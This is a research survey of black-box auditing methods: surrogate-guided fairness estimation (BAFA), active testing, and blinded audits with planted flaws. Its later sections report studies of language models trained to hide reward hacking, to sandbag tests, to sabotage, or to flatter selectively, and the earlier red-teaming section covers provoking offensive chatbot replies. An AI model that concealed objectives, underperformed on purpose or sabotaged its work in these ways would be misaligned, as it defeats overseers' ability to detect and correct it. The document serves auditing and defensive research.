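BAFA audits systems that return a score, such as a rating of how toxic a comment is. Take a random toxic comment and a random harmless one, both about the same group of people. The chance that the system gives the toxic comment the higher score is its AUC for that group. An AUC of 1 means that it ranks every toxic comment above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. BAFA estimates the difference between two groups,

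ΔAUC = AUC(group A) − AUC(group B).

If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about group A and 0.76 for comments about group B, the gap is 0.14, and the system is worse at telling toxic from harmless comments about group B.

This measure does not depend on a cut-off, so it suits commercial systems whose customers choose their own. But it can miss some unfairness. If a system added 0.2 to the score of every comment about group B, the order within the group would stay the same, and so would the gap, even though a website that deletes everything above 0.5 would delete more harmless comments about that group.

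### One round of an audit

The auditor needs a pool of inputs whose group and correct label she already knows. She starts by querying the target on one input from each combination of group and label, four in all.

She then trains two surrogates, both versions of BERT, a small open language model with 110 million parameters. Each has to reproduce every score the target has returned so far to within 0.01. Subject to that, one surrogate makes the gap over the whole pool as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible:

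h_max = argmax μ(h) and h_min = argmin μ(h), subject to |h(xᵢ) − sᵢ| ≤ 0.01 for every queried input xᵢ,

where μ(h) is the gap that surrogate h would have and sᵢ is the target's score. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the order of every pair unchanged, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. Hartmann and colleagues therefore replaced the count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth approximation.

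The two gaps form an interval, and the auditor uses its midpoint as her estimate. She next queries the target on the 16 inputs where the two surrogates' scores differ most. She adds the target's answers to her data, retrains both surrogates and repeats the process.

In a made-up example, the target ranks comments about group A perfectly, and the pool has only four comments about group B. The auditor has queried two of them.

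| Comment about group B | Target's score | High-gap surrogate | Low-gap surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Harmless 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Toxic 2 | Unknown | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Harmless 2 | Unknown | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

There are four pairs, each with one toxic and one harmless comment. The high-gap surrogate orders two of them correctly, which gives it an AUC of 0.5 and a gap of 0.5. The low-gap surrogate orders all four correctly, which gives it a gap of 0. The auditor's estimate is 0.25.

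She queries Toxic 2, where the surrogates differ most, and the target returns 0.35. After retraining, the high-gap surrogate still gives Harmless 2 a score of 0.60, while the low-gap surrogate now gives it 0.32. The high-gap surrogate orders three of the four pairs correctly and the low-gap surrogate orders all four, so the interval shrinks to between 0 and 0.25. If she had queried Harmless 2 instead and received 0.40, Toxic 2 could still have scored above or below both harmless comments, and the interval would not have shrunk.

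### Two audits with known answers

The first audit used about 50,000 public comments from CivilComments, a collection taken from news sites. The target was HateBERT, a version of BERT made for detecting abuse. Hartmann and colleagues had trained it on deliberately wrong labels for comments about marginalised groups, which gave it a gap of about 0.14.

The second audit targeted OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which read short biographies from the Bias-in-Bios dataset and rated how likely each person was to have each of 28 occupations. The audit compared how well the model identified professors among men and among women. Nobody had planted a bias, and the gap over some 50,000 biographies was only about 0.02 to 0.045.

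The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs first fell below 0.02 or 0.05.

| Method | CivilComments, 0.02 | CivilComments, 0.05 | Bias-in-Bios, 0.02 | Bias-in-Bios, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |
| BAFA's two surrogates with stratified queries | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| Plain Bayesian optimisation | 1,204 | 356 | 772 | 100 |
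| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |
| Sampling of borderline scores | 8,436 | 932 | 5,396 | 356 |

Stratified sampling draws inputs at random but keeps each group at its share of the pool. To reach an error of 0.02, BAFA needed about 1/41 as many queries as stratified sampling on CivilComments and about 1/5 as many on Bias-in-Bios. The CivilComments ratio is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the number of queries stratified sampling needed runs from 1,268 to 7,652.

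At an error of 0.05 on Bias-in-Bios, BAFA's advantage nearly disappeared, and plain Bayesian optimisation, which chooses queries with a simpler surrogate, needed fewer queries than BAFA. But this error level barely tests the methods, because the true gap was below 0.05 and an auditor could have met the standard by reporting a gap of zero without sending any queries. Even an error of 0.02 is large here, because it could be as big as the gap.

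BAFA also performed badly in the early rounds on Bias-in-Bios. After 100 queries, its average error was 0.098, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling and 0.043 for plain Bayesian optimisation. By 250 queries BAFA had caught up, at 0.022. After 1,000 queries its error was 0.018, but plain Bayesian optimisation had reached 0.012. BAFA is therefore a poor choice for an auditor limited to 100 queries to a large language model.

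BAFA also requires labels and computing time that the table leaves out. The auditor needs correct labels for the whole pool, whereas with stratified sampling she could label only the inputs she queries. Training the surrogates took 17 to 40 seconds per query, so the 144 queries on CivilComments would take about an hour and a half on one graphics processor. The extra work is worthwhile if queries are expensive or rationed, but not if the provider sells thousands of them for a few dollars.

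### Useful rankings from a poor copy

In the second row of the table, the method used surrogates to estimate the gap but not to choose the queries. On CivilComments, this alone reduced the number of queries from 5,956 to 457, a factor of 13. Using the surrogates to choose the queries as well reduced it to 144, a further factor of 3. On Bias-in-Bios, the two factors were 3.4 and 1.5. Most of the saving thus came from using the surrogates to estimate the gap, although using them to choose queries helped in all four comparisons.

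Choosing queries with surrogates helped long before a surrogate could have replaced the target. Hartmann and colleagues trained a separate BERT model to copy HateBERT's scores and tracked how quickly it improved. After a few hundred queries, it ranked comments much as HateBERT did, but its gap matched HateBERT's only after roughly 500 to 750 queries. Before that, it often got the direction of the gap right but was far off on the size. By then, BAFA had already reached an average error of 0.02, using surrogates fitted to fewer than 150 answers to choose its queries.

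BAFA could estimate the gap early, when a direct copy could not, probably because it takes the midpoint of two surrogates that err in opposite directions. If the true gap is 0.14 and the surrogates have gaps of 0.04 and 0.24, each is off by 0.10, but their midpoint is exactly right. The errors are not guaranteed to cancel out like this.

The figure of 500 to 750 queries comes from an easy case, because HateBERT has the same design as the surrogate. With GPT-4.1-mini, results were poor in the first 100 queries, which suggests that even a useful ranking took some time to develop. The surrogate's size seems to matter less. In a small comparison of three runs per model, a model with 66 million parameters did about as well as models with 110 and 125 million.

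An auditor cannot use a surrogate's average accuracy to judge how well it chooses queries. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) gives an extreme example from surrogate-driven design. Two surrogates had nearly the same average error on ordinary inputs, 0.247 and 0.252, but on the inputs that each selected, one never failed and the other always did. The paper recommends testing a surrogate on the inputs it selects, using the same procedure as in practice.

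### Whether the interval is a true bound

The true gap would always lie inside the interval if the target belonged to the class of models that BAFA searches and the training found the largest and smallest possible gaps. With BERT surrogates, the first condition holds fairly well for HateBERT but not at all for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues checked how often the interval contained the true gap.

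| | CivilComments | Bias-in-Bios |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the interval contained the true gap | 95.4% | 33.3% |
| Correlation between the interval's width and the actual error | 0.74 | 0.44 |

On Bias-in-Bios, the interval missed the true gap two times out of three. Hartmann and colleagues note that the misses were small, averaging about 0.01 over all rounds, and regard the interval's width as a useful rough guide to the error. They also warn against treating the interval as a guarantee when surrogate and target differ in design. Using the width as a rough guide is fair for a gap of 0.14, but when the gap is 0.02 to 0.045, a miss of 0.01 is a quarter to a half of the gap itself.

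The second condition is also doubtful, because BAFA's interval depends on the length of the search, whereas a true maximum would not. In tuning runs of a variant of BAFA, the average final width was 0.058 with six passes of training per round, 0.009 with eight and 0.139 with ten. A narrow interval may therefore mean only that the training failed to find the more extreme surrogates.

An auditor needs the interval to know when to stop. BAFA's rule is to stop once half the interval's width is below the error she will accept, so for an error of 0.02 the interval must be narrower than 0.04. The experiments did not use this rule. In tuning runs of the standard version with eight or ten passes, the final intervals still averaged 0.17 to 0.18 wide, although the estimates were off by only about 0.025. Someone who knew the true gap could see that the estimate was good enough after 144 queries, but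 an auditor following the stopping rule would probably have continued for much longer.

The auditor could reserve some queries for a separate stratified sample and compare its estimate with the surrogate-guided one. With 250 queries, stratified sampling had an average error of 0.064 on CivilComments and 0.043 on Bias-in-Bios, so the comparison would reveal only a serious failure of the surrogates.

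### Comparing many groups directly

BAFA compares two groups at a time, so auditing four groups means comparing six pairs. Each pair would need its own two surrogates, though the pairs could share the target's answers. Ajarra and Basu's September 2026 method handles all the groups together and learns only how a model treats them relative to one another.

Each query contains one person from every group, and the answer consists only of the differences between the model's decisions. Suppose the auditor submits one applicant from each of two groups. The answer is 1 if the model approves only the first, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it makes the same decision for both. If the model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the answers average 0.15 over many pairs. The auditor can pair the applicants in any way, because the average of the differences always equals the difference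 between the averages.

The method keeps every *bias probe* that fits the answers so far, instead of BAFA's two extreme surrogates. A bias probe is a candidate rule for the differences between groups. The auditor draws a random set of people, one per group, and checks what the remaining probes predict. She sends the query only if their predictions differ, then discards the probes that were wrong. At the end, she takes the largest gap between any two groups from one of the remaining probes.

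The probes can also indicate where a gap arises. Ajarra and Basu found that the estimated racial disparity in a model of criminal recidivism varied with the number of earlier arrests. They caution that such patterns do not show that a feature causes the disparity. BAFA returns one number for each pair of groups, though an auditor could look for similar clues in the inputs it selected.

They tested the method on linear models, random forests and small neural networks that predict recidivism, credit risk or student performance. After 1,000 queries, its estimates were generally much more accurate than those from random sampling or from reconstructing the model. Reconstruction sometimes had almost no error, because the list of candidates could include the target itself. An auditor of GPT-4.1-mini has no such list, so these results are little evidence of how well the method would work on language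 models. On the recidivism data, Yan and Zhang's method already had an error of only 0.00005, so halving that error makes no practical difference.

The query count is not directly comparable with BAFA's either. A query about four groups requires four decisions from the model, so 1,000 of them correspond to 4,000 ordinary queries. With an ordinary interface, the auditor would have to request each decision separately and calculate the differences herself. She would then see the individual decisions, and the owner would lose the method's main benefit, which is that it reveals less about the model. To keep it, the owner has to build an interface that returns only differences.

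An owner who controls such an interface could also falsify the answers. Ajarra and Basu's defence is to send many similar queries in place of each one and take the most common answer. When an adversary tried to falsify 40% of the answers about a linear recidivism model, the average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error from reconstruction rose from 0 to 0.074. The guarantee is expensive, however. If similar people always deserve the same answer, the number of repeats for each of N queries is

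R = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (1 − 2p)²,

where p is the chance of a false answer and δ the accepted risk of failure. With p = 0.4, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 530 repeats per query.

### Searching for failures

An auditor may care more about finding as many failures as possible, which researchers call red teaming, than about measuring an average gap. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of using a surrogate to guide this search. Its method searched for remarks that provoke offensive replies from chatbots, mainly BlenderBot-3B. A separate classifier scored each exchange from −1 to 1, and scores above 0 counted as offensive.

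Their surrogate was a Gaussian process, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of an untried remark from the scores of similar ones. It also gives a standard deviation, which is larger for remarks unlike any tried so far. The next query is the one with the highest *expected improvement*,

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)],

where f(x) is the unknown score and f⁺ is the score to beat. Suppose f⁺ is 0. Remark A has a predicted score of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and remark B has −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.50. Remark A will probably draw an offensive reply, but its expected improvement is only 0.05, compared with 0.15 for remark B, which might score far higher. The search therefore tries remark B.

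Ordinary Bayesian optimisation searches for the single highest score and raises f⁺ each time it finds a higher one. Lee and colleagues wanted many different failures, so they capped f⁺ at 0 even after finding an offensive reply, and they subtracted a penalty for remarks that resembled failures already found. The table shows the share of 20,000 queries that drew an offensive reply. The remarks came from pools that two language models, Bloom and OPT-66B, had written.

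| Method | Bloom pool | OPT-66B pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random remarks | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| Most offensive remarks first | 7.8% | 41.5% |
| Surrogate | 10.3% | 11.4% |
| Surrogate that also uses each remark's own offensiveness | 12.4% | 52.5% |
| The same, with permission to replace words | 41.2% | 72.3% |

On the Bloom pool, the basic surrogate found about 2,060 failures and random queries found 160. But sending the most offensive remarks, without learning anything from the chatbot, did nearly as well as the surrogate there and much better on the other pool. The surrogate's advantage is clearer for polite remarks that provoke offensive replies, and human testers also find such remarks harder to guess. After Lee and colleagues removed the offensive remarks from the Bloom pool, random queries drew offensive replies 0.6% of the time, the most offensive of the remaining remarks 3.1%, and the surrogate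 with word replacement 15.6%.

Some of these failures may be classifier errors. A search for high scores will favour exchanges that the classifier wrongly rates as offensive, just as a search on a surrogate favours the surrogate's errors. Lee and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold or human checks.

Hartmann and colleagues later tried Bayesian optimisation for estimating a gap. The plain version chose inputs with a Gaussian process but ignored BAFA's interval. A combined version used a Gaussian process to learn which kinds of query had narrowed the interval most in earlier rounds. They expected the combined version to beat the simple rule of querying where the surrogates differ most, but it needed more queries in all four comparisons, for example 256 instead of 144 on CivilComments.

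### Correcting for the choice of queries

On the Bloom pool, a failure rate calculated directly from the basic surrogate's queries would have been thirteen times too high. Any method that selects informative queries has this problem. In the BAFA experiments, for example, sampling borderline scores concentrated queries on a narrow range of inputs without correcting for this, and needed more queries than stratified sampling in every comparison.

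The auditor can correct the estimate if she knows how likely she was to pick each input. Suppose a surrogate marks 100 of 1,000 prompts as suspicious. The target fails on 40 of these and on 18 of the other 900, so its true failure rate is 5.8%. The auditor sends 50 prompts at random from each part and finds 20 failures among the suspicious prompts and one among the others. The raw rate is 21 out of 100, or 21%. But each suspicious prompt she sent represents two in the pool, and each of the others represents 18. The corrected rate is

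(20 × 2 + 1 × 18) / 1,000 = 5.8%.

Her counts will not always be exactly 20 and one, but the corrected estimate is right on average. Its standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 100 prompts drawn at random from the whole pool. Each failure found among the unsuspicious prompts moves the estimate by 1.8 points, so it becomes very unstable if the surrogate has missed many failures.

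When the probabilities change with every query, the weights are more complicated. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use an estimator called LURE, which multiplies the m-th result by

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1),

where N is the size of the pool, M the number of results the auditor can afford, and q_m the probability with which she picked that input. If she picks at random, every weight is 1. If N is 1,000, M is 100 and her first pick had only a tenth of the usual probability, its weight is 9.1.

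Berrada and colleagues estimated how well language models with up to 70 billion parameters classify text. Their surrogate was a smaller model that was given a few labelled examples in its prompt and needed no further training. When the surrogate chose the inputs and LURE corrected for that choice, the estimation error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. When the surrogate also supplied the estimate, the results were mostly much worse. Labels were scarce in most of these experiments. In a version closer to an audit, where labels were known but queries were scarce, the method beat random sampling on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

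Wrong labels in the pool can make a surrogate do badly. On a set of film reviews, the largest surrogate did badly because it led the search to mislabelled reviews. Of the 45 reviews on which the target seemed most mistaken, 75% had the wrong label.

Large weights are a serious problem when the target writes its answers freely. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that LURE did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate and target were often uncertain about different questions, so a few questions wrongly rated as unimportant got large weights and dominated the estimate. Their alternative resembles the example with suspicious prompts. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the researchers sort the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of its answers varies.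 They then sample at random within each group, taking more from groups where they expect the target's results to vary more. The estimate is right on average however poor the surrogate is, and the method needed 23% fewer labelled answers than random sampling for the same accuracy.

A saving of 23% is much smaller than BAFA's factor of 41, although the two studies measured different things. The difference is probably mainly because Liu and colleagues' surrogate only decides where to sample, whereas BAFA's surrogates also fill in the nearly 50,000 scores that the auditor never requested, and nothing corrects their errors. BAFA is more likely to query inputs from combinations of group and label that it has sampled too rarely, but this does not correct the estimate.

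*CELEUS* (2026) presents a way to let a surrogate fill in missing results and still correct for its errors. After each new result, the estimate of the failure rate is

(known results + surrogate's predictions for the rest) / N + (new result − surrogate's prediction for it) / (N · q),

where N is the size of the pool and q is the probability with which the auditor picked the new input. The second term is zero if the prediction was right. Averaged over all the inputs she might have picked, it exactly cancels the surrogate's total error. A poor surrogate makes this term vary a lot from one query to the next, which widens the final interval but does not make it wrong.

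Unlike an ordinary 95% interval, this one stays valid even if the auditor checks it after every query and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. The method achieves this by treating the audit as a series of bets. For each possible failure rate, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against that rate, on terms that would be fair if the rate were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor therefore rules out a rate once the gambler betting against it reaches 20 units, and the remaining rates form the interval.

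In tests on language models, this method reached the desired precision with 54% to 62% fewer labelled results than earlier methods. Surrogates of 7 to 8 billion parameters accounted for a modest part of this reduction. With them, the method needed 10% to 23% fewer labels than it did without them. It did not reduce queries to the target, because it ran the target on the whole pool before deciding which answers to grade. An auditor with few queries would have to choose inputs from the surrogate's output alone.

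*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to her needs. It uses other models' past answers to predict how a new model will do on each benchmark question, uses the predictions to choose the next question, and likewise gives an interval that is valid whenever she stops. She can therefore use other models' published answers as a surrogate when the benchmark is public. For prompts she wrote herself, she would first have to collect such answers from models she can run freely.

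## Controlled audits: blinded tests with planted flaws

In the BAFA experiments, the auditor knew which quantity to measure, but auditors often have to search for flaws without knowing whether there are any. If an auditor reports five real problems, nobody knows how many others she missed. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model, keep it secret from the auditor, and count how often she finds it.

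Controlled audits also need clean models, because an auditor who flags everything never misses a flaw. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) had language models review the code of backtests, which simulate how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. Each flawed backtest had a clean twin that differed in one detail of method. One DeepSeek model caught every flaw but also flagged 20.8% of the clean twins. When warned that a backtest might be clean, it still caught every flaw and flagged none of the clean twins. With an open-ended prompt, it flagged 93.8% of the clean twins.

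### Thirty-two stroke models

Liu and Yang ran a blinded test on models trained on real patients. Their data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in 36 countries in the 1990s. Each model takes 25 clinical variables, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, and returns the log-odds of a bad outcome within six months. Four kinds of model and two outcomes (death, and death or dependency) gave eight clean models. Liu and Yang made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy by adding a term δ(x) to its output:

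f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x).

| Kind of flaw | What δ adds to the log-odds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | −1 for patients who share two or three traits | Women who have lost half their field of vision |
| Reversed effect | −2 times the effect of one risk factor | Older patients get a lower risk of death than younger ones |
| Implausible step | +1 or −1 above a cut-off | Everyone with a systolic blood pressure above 159 |

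A shift of −1 in log-odds lowers a predicted risk from 50% to 27%. In a reversal, a factor that used to raise a patient's log-odds by 0.8 now lowers them by 0.8.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, audited each of the 32 models three times in separate sessions. It could write and run code, and could call a function that returned the audited model's log-odds for any patients Astra made up. It had no access to the weights or training data. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it asked for three kinds of problems: subgroups, wrong directions and steps. Astra also had to submit a surrogate, a formula that reproduced the model's log-odds.

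Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules and the answer key for the planted flaws before the first run, and a program did the judging. A subgroup counted as found if at least half of the patients who were in either the reported or the planted group were in both. Error messages in an early version of the tool exposed the layer of code that added the flaw, but Liu and Yang noticed this in time to keep the audit blind. After the runs, they checked the tool calls for attempts to look inside the tool and found none in the query-only audits.

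### What the auditor found

On average, Astra's surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds (measured by R²), compared with 95.9% for a simpler surrogate fitted by an analyst. They were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42, so a clinician could not understand one at a glance.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. This is less evidence than it seems, because the three runs on a model always agreed. If the results of m runs on the same model have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth only

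n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 72 / (1 + 2 × 1) = 24

independent ones. The result is therefore 23 flaws out of 24, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. The flaw that Astra missed was the smallest of the reversals. It reversed an effect of 0.29, whereas the other reversed effects ranged from 0.44 to 1.75.

A script that used no language model found all 24. Liu and Yang wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw, and they gave it a list of established risk factors, which Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. The comparison therefore favours the script, as they acknowledge. It still suggests that an auditor who knows what kind of flaw to expect may not need a language model.

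### The cost in false and trivial reports

Astra also reported many other problems. Of its 1,132 reports, a program could check 1,089 on the audited models. A reported step or subgroup passed if the model showed an average effect of at least 0.25 in the stated direction, and a reported reversal passed if the factor's average effect was negative. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail, but 60% did.

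| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: real on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Liu and Yang divided the failures into these three groups after seeing the results. Almost all the small effects were steps in models built from decision trees or similar components, whose predictions change in steps by design. The median step was 0.15, which would raise a risk of 50% to about 54%. Astra had described these models correctly, but few users would want to hear about every step.

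Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs on flawed models. But it also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those the first problem was not in the model. An auditor who does not know whether her model has a serious flaw therefore cannot simply trust the first problem listed.

She can check each report with further queries. To test a step, she could query the model on each of 100 patients just below and just above the cut-off, using 200 queries in total. The runs on clean models listed about 17 problems on average, so checking all of them this way would take about 3,400 queries. She could avoid most of these queries by first dropping the problems that the auditor estimated to be small.

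Even a report that passes describes only the model and may not hold for new patients, because much of what a faithful surrogate copies is noise that the target learned in training. Astra also flagged 601 relationships in the clean models as ones a doctor would not expect. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables.

### Why the weights added little

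Liu and Yang repeated the audit of the two clean neural networks with the weights loaded into the tool. The surrogates' R² averaged 0.951, compared with 0.947 with queries alone. Liu and Yang did not try this on any flawed model, so the comparison covers only how well Astra described a network.

Their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), fills this gap with simulated patients who had suffered bleeding around the brain. In one network, Liu and Yang imitated a realistic fault in the data. Families might take dying women farmers over 65 home from hospital, so that their deaths go unrecorded and a model learns to underestimate their risk. With a tool for running code, Astra found this subgroup in all three runs with the weights and all three with only predictions. In six runs on an unbiased version of the network, it raised one false alarm, when it had the weights.

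The weights add little because an auditor has to compute with them before they tell her anything. A network with one hidden layer, like this one, computes

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ tanh(wⱼ · x + bⱼ),

and no single weight in it stands for women farmers over 65. To learn how the network treats them, she has to put their data in for x and work out the sum, which is exactly what a query does.

When Astra had the weights but could not run code, it recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in only four of six runs on networks with 3,457. In the two failed runs, it could not carry out the calculation it had planned, so it calculated the slope for one typical patient and applied it to everyone else. With the code tool, it recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. Twelve of those runs used only predictions.

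This argument depends on a plentiful supply of queries. In the stroke audits, the tool limited each call to 60 seconds and 20,000 characters of output but did not limit the number of patients, so one call could easily use more than the 1,000 queries that Hartmann and colleagues took as a typical budget. When queries are scarce, reading the weights can work better. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small radiotherapy-planning networks and no tools. It named the planted flaw in 16 of 18 networks, and did worse when it had to rely on a limited number of queries instead.

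### How far the result carries

The planted flaws were easy to trigger because each affected subgroup covered 6% to 13% of the patients and depended on only two or three traits. If an auditor sets yes-or-no traits by coin toss, one made-up patient in eight will have a given set of three traits, compared with one in 1,024 for a given set of ten. The prompt also described the kinds of problem to look for, so, as Liu and Yang point out, their study does not show what Astra would find without that hint.

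The study also does not show how much the surrogate helped. A surrogate can score highly without reproducing the flaw, as in the loan example. The analyst's surrogate had no term for either of the subgroups planted in the logistic regressions, but it scored at least 0.968 on each of those models. Astra's surrogates could include products of two variables but not of three, yet Astra found a subgroup defined by three yes-or-no traits in all three runs, so it cannot have relied only on the formula it submitted. It may have fitted other models or compared groups of patients directly, as the script did.

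An older benchmark suggests that an auditor can miss small flaws even when warned that they might exist. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) let language models query more than 2,000 functions built with known descriptions. One function returns the capital of any country except those in South America. The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Current models are far stronger, so this figure is out of date, but one cause of failure would be a problem for any auditor. The agents tended to grasp a function's general behaviour but miss small regions where it behaved differently, which MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* attributes to too few queries in those regions. The instructions for numeric functions had warned that there might be such a region.

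Suppose a function of one number behaves oddly on an interval of length 10 somewhere between −128 and 128. Twenty random queries miss the interval about 45% of the time, but 26 queries spaced 10 apart always hit it. A grid like this is impossible with 25 variables, let alone with text, so the auditor needs another way to decide where to look, which good example inputs can provide. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten inputs, two of them relevant, its success rate at identifying the concept a function responds to rose from 56% to 89%. GPT-4 did just as well when it saw only the function's outputs for those ten inputs and ran no experiments of its own.

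### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers can train a language model to deny a flaw when asked, which they can't do with a stroke model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers during training, and not to reveal this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is weak evidence that access matters, because even if it made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the single failure was that team's.

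Later work on the same model supports it to some extent. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that solved the game in 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel agents. The agent's most important tools were a search of the training data and methods for examining the model's internals. But the researchers had used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated its results.

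*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result on a much larger set of models. It tested 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the best three tools. All three worked by querying the target. A second language model wrote many varied prompts, and the agent read the target's responses. The same techniques without the second model did no better than chat, so the gain came from trying a wide range of inputs.

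One of these tools makes the target write the user's side of a conversation. When prompted this way, a model that praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it, but treated other people normally, invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the selective praise in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model, whereas chat alone rarely revealed it. An auditor may not be able to use such tools on a commercial system, because the tools need more control over the prompt format than many chat interfaces allow.

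Tools that read or altered the target's internals helped the agent only with the models that were easiest to audit, and made it slightly less successful on average with the models trained hardest to conceal their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often followed false leads from a noisy tool, or saw the right clue and failed to interpret it.

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included innocent models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where a team of auditors had to decide which of five language models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two culprits and suspecting all three innocent models. When it was also allowed to train the models, it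 classified two correctly. Anthropic's own audit procedure did better on an easier task, in which the models had not been trained to hide their sabotage. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a researcher working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones.

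| What the auditor had to find | Mainly or only queries | More access |
|---|---|---|
| Biased subgroup in a simulated clinical network | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs with the weights |
| Hidden objective in a language model | 0 of 1 team | 3 of 3 teams with the weights and training data |
| Hidden behaviours, easiest AuditBench models | 40% of runs with chat, 87% with the best prompting tool | 47% of runs on average with a tool for the model's internals |
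| Underperforming language models | 1 of 5 classified correctly | 2 of 5 with permission to train the models |

In the last row, the auditors could also examine the models' internals from the start, but they relied mostly on the models' answers. Across these tests, access to the weights alone rarely made much difference. Extra access helped most clearly when auditors could also search the training data or train the target further, and a surrogate cannot replace either kind of access.

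### Questioning a copy

None of these language model audits used a surrogate, but Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) did in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. Their method builds on the finding that a model can pick up a teacher's hidden traits from unrelated data. For each of 14 AuditBench models, they trained a copy of its original base model on the AuditBench model's answers to everyday requests. They then asked the copies about themselves, hoping that a copy would learn the hidden trait faster than it learned to conceal it.

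When asked directly, the targets admitted their hidden behaviour in 22% of answers on average, and the copies in 65%. The copies' rate is somewhat inflated because Prasanna and colleagues tested each copy at many points during training and took the highest rate. Even so, the confessions were useful to an auditor. Given three randomly chosen replies and not told the behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified at least its topic 78% of the time for the copies and 38% for the targets.

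The team also checked whether copying produces confessions by itself. They trained a copy of a model with no planted behaviour, and for 12 of the 14 behaviours the copy "confessed" in at most 1.5% of answers. For the other two, the rate reached 16.5%, partly because a model pressed to name a secret goal tends to invent one about keeping users engaged. An auditor who skipped this control could mistake the invented goal for a real one.

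The copies could describe a target's hidden behaviour without being trained on examples of it. One target becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on, which a single reply cannot show. Its copies were trained only on single replies, yet they described this behaviour in over 80% of answers. In a separate test, removing every training example that displayed the hidden behaviour made no significant difference.

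The method is demanding. Each copy learned from about 32,000 examples, and the main experiments used the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely next words. The copy also had to share the target's base model. Copies built on a smaller Llama model confessed in only 18% of answers, less often than the targets themselves. Targets given a stronger form of training against confession admitted almost nothing, and their copies confessed in only 7% of answers. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that such targets no longer represent their own behaviour clearly enough for a copy to learn about it.

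The auditor still has to check a copy's confession on the target. She can test for the behaviour instead of asking about it, which would be pointless because the target has learned to deny it. If a copy admits to favouring Russia, she can send the target pairs of policy questions that differ only in the country concerned.

### What a test on language models would need

To measure what a surrogate contributes, researchers would have to give two groups of auditors the same targets and the same number of queries, and let only one group fit a surrogate. The queries used for fitting should count towards the total. Prasanna and colleagues trained their copies on 32,000 examples but did not test what an auditor could have found by sending that many queries directly to the target.

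The targets should include clean models and models with flaws of many sizes, including some flaws that the auditors will probably miss, so that the results show where each method stops working. The auditors' instructions should not name the kinds of flaw. Some flaws should appear only in rare circumstances, although no test can cover backdoors that no feasible number of queries would reveal. Some targets should behave better when a prompt looks like a test. If a classifier decides whether a reply shows the flaw, the researchers should report its errors separately from the auditors'.

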